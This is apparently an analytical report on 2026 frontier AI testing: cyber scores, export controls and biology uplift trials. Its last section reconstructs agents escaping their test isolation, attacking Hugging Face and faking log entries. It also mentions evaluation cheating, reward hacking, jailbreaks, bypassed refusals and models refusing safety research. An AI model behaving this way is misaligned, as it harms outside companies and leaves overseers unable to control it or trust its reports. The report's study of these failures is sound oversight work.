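| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | not given |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% | 17 |

The intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap between 31% and 60%. Nobody could say with confidence from these numbers alone that the newer Mythos Preview was better than the first. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a 37% chance of a gap at least this large between two equally good models. The main evidence for a real improvement is the newer version's success on "Cooling Tower".

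This matters less if an official only wants to know whether the model can do it at all, because one clean success is enough to show that. If a rule depends on how often the model succeeds, ten attempts can easily mislead. In the earlier example, Larch's threshold was finishing the whole hospital range in at least one attempt out of ten. A model with a true rate of exactly 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10), and the testers would wrongly report that it was below the threshold. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points either side of 30% would take about 80 attempts, at up to 100 million tokens each.

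The average number of steps completed tells a government more about the same ten attempts than the number that succeeded, because an attempt that stalls at step 30 counts for more than one that stalls at step 5. A government that receives only the number of successes should ask for the average as well.

### Why two governments could report different numbers

Suppose the British and American institutes each give Larch ten attempts at the same range under identical conditions, and its true success rate is 45%. There is about a 14% chance that one institute records three or fewer successes while the other records six or more. Their reports would then seem to describe different models, even though neither institute had made a mistake.

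Two institutes never test under quite identical conditions. They may hold different versions of a model, as the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview show, or choose different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, also gives the American institute's own scores for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On a set of capture-the-flag challenges, Mythos Preview scored 65.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%. The first gap is about five times the 95% margin of error, but the second is within its margin and could be chance. Still, if one country used the first test and another used the second, one minister could hear that Mythos Preview was far ahead and the other that GPT-5.5 was slightly better.

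The token budget probably makes the most difference. Around the start of July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that success on the institute's cyber tasks kept rising as models were allowed more tokens. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and none finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. Older models stalled early, so extra tokens didn't help them, but AISI and the testing company Irregular found that since November 2025 the best models have been able to use budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

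Token budgets can also use different units. CAISI gave models a million "weighted" tokens for its capture-the-flag challenges. It counts output in full, new input at 23%, and all input, including text the model rereads, at a further 2%. A run with 100,000 tokens of output and 2 million of input, of which 200,000 were new, uses 186,000 weighted tokens, or 2.1 million by a plain count. For a run like this, an official who compared a weighted budget with a plain one without reading the appendix would be off by a factor of about eleven.

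Testers must also decide which safeguards to leave on. CAISI had the developers' outer filters switched off but left in place the models' trained refusals. Another government testing the version sold to the public would partly be measuring how often the model refused to help.

Cheating can also make scores hard to compare. CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved three tasks in an older cyber test by looking up the answers online. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If one institute reads the transcripts and excludes passes gained by cheating while another counts them, their totals will differ even if the model behaved the same way in both tests.

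These effects show up in the institutes' figures. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench on July 8, and its joint assessment with AISI about two weeks later gave 24%. Chance might explain part of the difference, and a change in the set-up probably explains the rest. The institutes' broader estimates agree more closely. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, and AISI put the gap between leading open and closed models at four to seven months. Governments can probably rely more safely on each other's rough estimates of a model's abilities than on each other's percentages.

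### How fast the abilities are growing

AISI tracks progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take an expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes.

In February 2026 AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time from the eight months given earlier to 4.7 months. The new estimate implies almost sixfold growth in a year, rather than nearly threefold. Going from 16 minutes to about two hours takes three doublings, which would take 14 months at the new rate instead of two years.

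AISI describes the revision as a real acceleration. Newer models had done better than the old curve implied, and the new curve starts in late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The choice of starting date alone has a large effect on the estimate. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that ran its own study with ten security professionals, got a doubling time of 9.8 months counting from 2019 and 5.7 months counting from 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's own estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out one model at a time. It also calculated 4.2 months from METR's data on general software tasks. Several groups therefore agree on a doubling time of roughly four to six months since 2024, although they all use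 much the same method.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the revised curve too. AISI said it couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. This was partly because its tasks were too easy to show the models' limits. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too when the testers lifted the cap on tokens.

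AISI had set that cap, 2.5 million tokens per task, low so that it could compare new models with old ones. In its later work with a budget of 50 million tokens, the estimated task length for the best models rises from about 2 hours to about 14, and the trend for models of the past year is about 60% steeper. If the same correction applied to the whole period since 2024, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to about three. This calculation is rough because AISI measured the steeper trend on fewer models. The 14-hour figure is also uncertain because it exceeds the longest task AISI had in May, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

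Other tests have hit the same ceiling. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted a Stanford University warning that models now max out within months on tests meant to last for years. Officials can plan on the assumption that the abilities of spring 2026 will look modest by spring 2027. None of these curves can show when a particular ability will arrive, and AISI doesn't claim they can.

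### Who was allowed to use the models

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could strengthen their defences before similar models became common. Within the US government, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing institute (CAISI) had the model when CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect American infrastructure, did not.

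On June 9 Anthropic released two successors. Mythos 5 remained restricted, and Fable 5 offered similar abilities to the public with strong safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign persons, in the United States or abroad, from using either model without an export licence. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for all customers to comply.

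Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, known flaws, and it said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, though testers from the US government, AISI and elsewhere had spent thousands of hours looking. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) says that Amazon and other companies had warned the department about jailbreaks, so the concern didn't come from officials alone. Outsiders can't tell who was right without the government's evidence.

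The order appears to have been about safeguards. Nobody has cited a new capability score as the reason for it. The two sides seem to have agreed that the underlying model was powerful, but they disagreed about how much of its capability a jailbreak could unlock. The range results couldn't settle this, because testers switch off the outer safeguards before they measure capability.

In late June the government let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 the department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned to the public from July 1. Mythos 5 went back only to vetted US organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with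 them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order came ten days after the White House had announced a voluntary system of review, and it showed developers that Washington could withdraw a model worldwide in an afternoon.

OpenAI's restrictions came from its own Preparedness Framework, which it uses to grade its models' dangerous abilities. The upper levels are High and Critical. In the 2025 edition, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. "The Last Ones" has no defences, so finishing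 it wouldn't show that a model had reached either level.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on a model called Astra wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. In September, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra and said it was the first to reach the Critical cyber level. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and found previously unknown, exploitable flaws in browser and operating-system targets. Only two months earlier, CAISI had put Mythos Preview at 57% on the benchmark, which now can't measure further improvement.

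OpenAI made the Critical judgement about its own model, but an outside evaluator, Irregular, also tested Astra. It used current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws or prepared route, which addresses the main weakness of "The Last Ones". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on the easy tasks, against 14% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% on the medium tasks, against 15%. These results support a large jump in ability, but they don't independently confirm that Astra has crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold.

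### Whether the same ability helps defenders

A company that wants to fix its software has to find the flaws first, just as an attacker does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes this point in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) and adds that abilities considered advanced today may become routine defensive practice. If that's right, a government that restricts a model for its hacking skill may do more harm than good.

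The figures from Project Glasswing give this objection some support. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks on one's own systems) in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview on a par with elite security researchers.

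It's harder to say how much of this was due to the new model. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model found problems better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the clear advance was in building exploits, where it estimated the model was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval, 3 to 13 months).

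This weakens the objection somewhat. Defenders gain most from finding flaws, which is where the leap in capability is least certain. They use exploits mainly to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, which saves their staff a lot of time, but attackers need exploits. ExploitBench puts the model in a situation close to an attacker's, because it provides a flawed program together with the fix. When a vendor publishes a fix, attackers have much the same information and can target everyone who hasn't installed it. As models get better at turning fixes into exploits, users have less time to update.

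The usual reply to the objection is that defenders should get access first, so that they can find and repair flaws while the model is still out of attackers' reach. This is sensible, but how much it helps depends on which defenders get access. The Glasswing partners that reported results include Amazon's cloud division and Cloudflare, which are well defended, unlike the network in "The Last Ones". A small hospital benefits only if these firms repair software it uses and someone there installs the update. In late June, priority went to American infrastructure, so a Danish power company that depended on the same software had to wait. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the security industry that month, when Anthropic was hoping to extend access to more businesses.

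The suspension therefore definitely harmed defenders, while its benefit depended on whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. A staged release is easier to justify if defenders use the time it gives them. They may not have long, because open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. People whom no developer has vetted could therefore have something like the abilities of April's Mythos Preview before the end of 2026. After its April test, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems, configure them securely and keep full logs.

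## Biological and chemical weapons: the laboratory trial of help for novices

Testers can let a model attack a test network by itself and see whether it succeeds, but growing a virus requires a person to do the bench work. Testers therefore need to measure uplift, meaning how much the model helps that person. Uplift can be small even when the model supplies a lot of information, because the user may find the same advice elsewhere or be unable to act on it. A model whose information has gaps could still provide a lot of uplift if it helped at the step where most beginners give up.

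The cheapest way to study whether a model could help novices is a written test that compares the model's score with experts' scores. Developers also ask experts to plan a task with the model and rate how much it helped. In a laboratory trial, people with and without the model attempt the work, and researchers count how many in each group finish. Only the laboratory trial includes the practical problems that can arise between getting a correct answer and growing a living culture, but it takes months.

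### The trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries on search pages.

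The participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. The organisers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions and didn't say which materials in the inventory to use. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

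The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). One more success in the first group and one fewer in the second would have put the group with models ahead.

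Most of the other results favour the models. The model group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who came to nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant gap. Model users also finished this task about six days sooner. When the researchers split the work into 22 smaller steps, the model group was ahead on 21 of them. These leads are not independent, because anyone who never starts a task also fails all its later steps, so an early lead carries through.

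So few people finished that the researchers added an unplanned analysis, pooling all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 of 100 beginners would succeed with the internet alone, about 28 would succeed with AI as well, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52. Analyses chosen after the data are in deserve some suspicion because researchers can pick a flattering one, but the alternatives they tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

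### What the result rules out

The trial makes a large average effect unlikely. If mid-2025 models had tripled beginners' success on this sort of task, the pooled estimate would very probably have been higher. The interval also includes no effect and a modest negative effect, although the researchers put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. The organisers chose its size on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Success was rarer than that, so even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference.

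The trial also did not imitate a real attempt very closely. The organisers made the work easier by supplying a fully equipped laboratory, simplifying the DNA task and never asking anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But they also forbade homework and outside help and stopped after eight weeks, whereas a real plotter could take a year and recruit a friend who had studied biology.

An average can also mislead here, because one success may be enough to cause harm. Perhaps the most worrying result is that five beginners, working in a stocked laboratory, completed the core tasks without AI.

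The best available answer to how much uplift should alarm a government is a forecast. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Fivefold is well above the top of the 2025 interval. But respondents to the survey that accompanied the trial had wrongly predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without, so these forecasts need wide error bars.

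### Why written tests gave a different answer

OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's organisers (METR, 2026). Participants in the trial could use o3 whenever they liked.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. Some could use AI models, while others had only the internet. Those with models were about four times as accurate. The table ranges from tests of the model alone to laboratory work.

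| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o3 answers virology troubleshooting questions (METR) | experts in their own specialty | beat 94% of them |
| Novices solve biology problems on a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | novices with internet only | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Non-experts write a laboratory protocol (UK AI Security Institute) | a group with internet only | odds of a feasible one 4.7 times higher (2.8 to 7.9) |
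| Novices complete the core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | novices with internet only | 5.2% against 6.6% |

Chance would not easily explain the gap between the last two rows. If models had also multiplied the odds of completing the laboratory tasks by 4.7, about a quarter of the model group would have finished, but one person in 19 did.

Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions. A beginner with a cloudy flask doesn't know which details matter, so can't ask the question the model would have answered well. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, beginners with models often did worse than the models alone. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph. Yet the UK AI Security Institute found that in mid-2025 models began to outperform experts on questions that combine a beginner's description with a picture of the problem.

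The models also gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues found that they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner, but got them right no more often than the internet group. In the institute's own tests, models could similarly look up the pieces of a DNA design but struggled to put them together in the correct order. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' chats. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), they reported frequent incorrect advice and concluded that a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only thing holding people back. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's estimate is probably already too low for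 current models.

Some of what beginners need is hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to keep a dish sterile. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less confident in them, while people without them became more confident that a model would have helped.

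The UK AI Security Institute is more confident that the advice helps in the laboratory. The best models scored almost 90% higher than experts on its troubleshooting questions, or about 83% against 44%. The institute also says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no figures and didn't say how a group without a model did. Heavier users may have succeeded more often only because keen participants both ask more and work harder, and the Boston trial found no link between use and success in growing cells. The institute has strong evidence that models help with written work, but its laboratory claim can't be assessed without the data.

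### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic assesses its models against two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and to use them. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace the handful of world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

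"CB-1" on a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, is closer to an assumption than a test result. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and that it would class Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. It treated Opus 5 the same way in July, and has since done so with Mythos 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5. But it considered the weaker Sonnet 5 to be of limited help, with some uncertainty, to people who otherwise couldn't develop biological or chemical weapons.

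Because of this default, a company can apply the threshold even though no public laboratory trial has shown significant uplift on the full task. Hong and colleagues started by assuming, as is normal in trials, that models make no difference, and tested whether the data contradicted this, whereas Anthropic starts by assuming that a strong model is dangerous. A trial with nine successes in total has too little data to overturn either assumption.

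The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose the developer of the imaginary model Larch thinks there is a 10% chance that it gives beginners dangerous help. That is too low to report as a scientific finding, but it is ample reason to install a filter. Filters can also hinder useful research. When Fable 5's filters block a biology question in the ordinary app, the user gets an answer from an older model, and some of those users are working on vaccines. Anthropic has reasoned this way since 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because, according to the *System card*, it could not rule out this kind of help.

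Other evidence suggests that models do help, but it comes from planning exercises. Anthropic had seven chemists with doctorates work with Mythos 5 and three others work with only the internet, and reported significant uplift from the model. In a biological exercise, five teams of three drew up plans with the model's help, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Beginners would probably do worse. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in September, it observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Some of the model's dose and yield figures turned out to be guesses.

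A company that installs protections by default, as a precaution, has less reason to find out whether the model needed them. Anthropic says that it may then go into less detail on whether a model crossed the threshold. An official who reads "CB-1" therefore learns more about the company's caution than about the model.

The decision on CB-2 was much closer. The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise about protecting crops from an engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

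With only six teams, non-specialists would have taken both top places one time in five even if all the teams had been equally good. Still, the result makes a large advantage for specialists less likely, which matters because CB-2 is defined by scarce expertise. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from those of the non-specialists.

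Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold because it rarely had new ideas and showed poor judgement, for instance by carrying out plans in which it had detected a flaw. Anthropic gave similar reasons for Mythos 5.1. Both decisions are defensible, but the wording of the threshold made them easier to justify. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, records that the earlier version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The current version requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this change a clarification. Yet it believes that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team's work on new biological weapons and materially improve the team's chances of success, which might have been enough to meet the threshold under the earlier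 wording.

### Whether materials and manual skill are the real barrier

Sceptics think this focus on advice leaves out what stops most people from making such a weapon. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, reports their argument that information isn't enough, because the maker also needs advanced knowledge, specialised equipment and biological materials that are hard to get. Commenting on work by trained researchers, Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, says AI amplifies existing expertise and doesn't remove the need for it. On this view, the more immediate danger comes from organisations that already have laboratories and staff.

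The known cases of attempted misuse fit this fairly well. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some got round the restrictions after the system blocked their first requests. These people weren't novices, and legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so it's hard to tell who meant harm. It isn't clear that answers from AI tools helped at all in an alleged plot in India to make a poison. The planning exercises also give the sceptics some support, since the teams working on biological scenarios with Mythos 5 reported that it helped least with acquiring materials and with production.

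Some researchers reply that manual skill is a weaker defence than it sounds. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) use the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They warn that safety assessments that rely on "tacit knowledge", the know-how people acquire by doing, may create a false sense of security. However, a single bomber's success with chemistry is weak evidence about biology, and his case is remembered because he succeeded.

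The Boston trial is better evidence on this point. In the internet group, 55.3% managed to grow cells, supposedly the task that beginners couldn't learn without a mentor. Far more people than the organisers had expected failed the DNA task, which required them to choose the right pieces and materials. Hand skills therefore seem to be a smaller barrier than the sceptics assume, and getting correct technical advice, which better models can supply, seems to be a larger one.

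The trial didn't test the argument about materials, because the organisers supplied everything. Access to materials is also where governments can do most. RAND, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, says that no single safeguard is enough and recommends several layers, including restricted access to models and ingredient screening. Checks on who buys dangerous materials would still work if someone broke a model's filters or downloaded an open-weight model that had none.

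None of these barriers would stop a state. Anthropic thinks that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of using Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model. The trial tested help for novices, so it is not evidence about this danger, because a state can hire biologists.

### Why so little of this evidence is public

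No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to be public. The US testing institute, CAISI, has published detailed cyber scores for named models. It has seemingly published nothing on how much models help with biological or chemical weapons, although its agreements with developers cover both. The UK institute hopes to release more of its laboratory results. Britain has also announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. The lab could run novice trials, but its reports on the two companies' models would need some protection from their influence as funders.

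Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most fields. A cyber tester can describe a software flaw once the vendor has fixed it, but there is no comparable fix for the human body's vulnerability to disease or poison. A frank report would explain where beginners got stuck and which advice helped them continue, and anyone with bad intentions could use it as a guide. Even the questions in a good test reveal which problems experts consider decisive. The UK institute therefore withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, so outsiders can't check the quality of those tasks.

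Testers can't always check their own results either. Anthropic had no way to test the biological designs from its exercises, so experts had to judge whether they would work. Building a dangerous design to test it would be what the threshold is meant to prevent.

Hong and colleagues avoided much of this by choosing a harmless virus. A board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security also assessed the risks of publication before approving it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial, had one seat on the board but no authority over the trial's design. The last session took place in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than two months later.

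## Acting outside human control: the Hugging Face break-in and the tests for it

With cyber-attacks and weapons, officials mostly worry that a model will help someone with bad intentions. Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them, can happen without anyone intending harm. Together, the Seoul statement, the European code and China's framework cover three abilities that would contribute to it: a model's ability to work independently for a long time, copy itself to other machines, and deceive its evaluators. Testers have since had to add a fourth, the ability to coordinate with other agents.

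Most of these abilities have ordinary uses. A company may well want an agent that works for three days without supervision and delegates work to other agents. The danger is that an agent will use these abilities to pursue something nobody asked for, so its propensity to do that matters here as much as its capability. If the imaginary model Larch attacked an outside system unprompted in one job out of a thousand, and customers gave it a million jobs a month, it would carry out a thousand such attacks a month.

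On the simplified self-replication tasks described earlier, the best success rate rose from under 5% to over 60%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that this doesn't guarantee success in real conditions, and a simple calculation shows why. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of eleven consecutive steps would complete them all about once in 280 attempts. With a 95% chance at each step, it would succeed more than half the time. The calculation is crude because real agents can retry failed steps, but it shows how quickly a poor overall success rate could become a good one. AISI doesn't appear to have published newer figures.

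### The break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of two of its models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, a model must exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden text. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

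OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other and the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers, gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. In its technical report, OpenAI described this as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

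OpenAI published its 37-page account on August 26. The same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. Its authors, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Together the two accounts give this sequence:

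| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | left each other notes on a shared internal service, then reached the internet | a team at OpenAI noticed both |
| June 26–27 | took administrator control of the service | responders got an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| July 4–7 | overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI wiped the service, blocked the weaknesses it knew of and restarted the tests |
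| July 8–9 | set up a new message board | no known response |
| July 10–13 | got hold of Hugging Face login details, broke in and spread | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| July 16–17 | kept using the board | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was safe |
| July 19–20 | took control of part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure | an alert led OpenAI to the link with Hugging Face, and it stopped the tests |

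OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer and did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until three days later, a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI had not deliberately stopped the attack. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators never learned why. Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later.

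### What the agents were after

The first explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in late July, was that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test. Fortune quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Based on about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought (the text a model produces as it works through a problem), Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Words like "believed" here describe what that text stated. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task. They also believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a text obtained in the wrong way. So they wanted to know how the scorer worked, and they hoped Hugging Face held records of earlier runs that would show them.

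OpenAI's scorer did not run this check, though hundreds of these agents broke into another company to get around it. Any of the agents could have handed in the text and received full marks.

OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. The investigators' version fits the timing better, since the agents could generate the answers before they targeted Hugging Face, and many had already concluded that the intended solution was impossible. The difference matters because a tester can secure an answer key much more easily than everything that might contain a clue about how the test is scored.

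The agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% still joined in. They expected the results to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and others recruited agents that had little working budget left for such experiments. The investigators think the group reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached, even over a very long run.

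A few agents held back. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a discussion of the findings on the LessWrong forum, pointed to one agent that had recognised the attack as malicious and stayed away. They also praised another for vetoing a plan to trick people, although this agent had found the Hugging Face login details. These exceptions are hardly reassuring, but they show that an agent in this position could work out for itself that it should stop.

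At least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of which appeared to the investigators to be small trials. In the cases they saw, the agents aimed to fool the scoring program, not human readers. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the faked entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the company means a different set of logs.

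The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI restricted it to events up to July 13, could redact the text, and had blocked access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so nobody could question or rerun it. Three people could not read all the material, so GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, did most of the reading. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Commenters on LessWrong argued that such an inquiry should not be called independent. The investigators wrote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced their judgement calls during drafting, though they stood by their conclusions.

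The numbers are probably sound, because the investigators could trace nearly every message they sampled to the agent that wrote it. The account of motive depends more on which passages the software selected for them.

### What no test had predicted

No published test appears to have predicted that agents on separate tasks would organise themselves and attack an outside company. The closest earlier government work, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It confirmed no sabotage, although two Anthropic models often refused to help with safety-relevant research. This result is reassuring and may be correct, but the study covered other models and another kind of misconduct, and a model that never sabotages research might still break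 into a website to pass a test.

The warnings came from OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the company's account as a series of signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. On June 27, for example, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, but the managers responsible for incidents didn't understand what the board was or why it mattered, even after the failure in early July.

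OpenAI later searched the research model's training records and found that the behaviour had grown during training. The training rewarded the model for completing tasks, and some tasks had loopholes. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It accessed the original through a weakness in the set-up, copied it and received the reward, which made similar conduct more likely. Over one training run, unauthorised communication remained about as common but became more serious, as agents increasingly shared data they shouldn't have.

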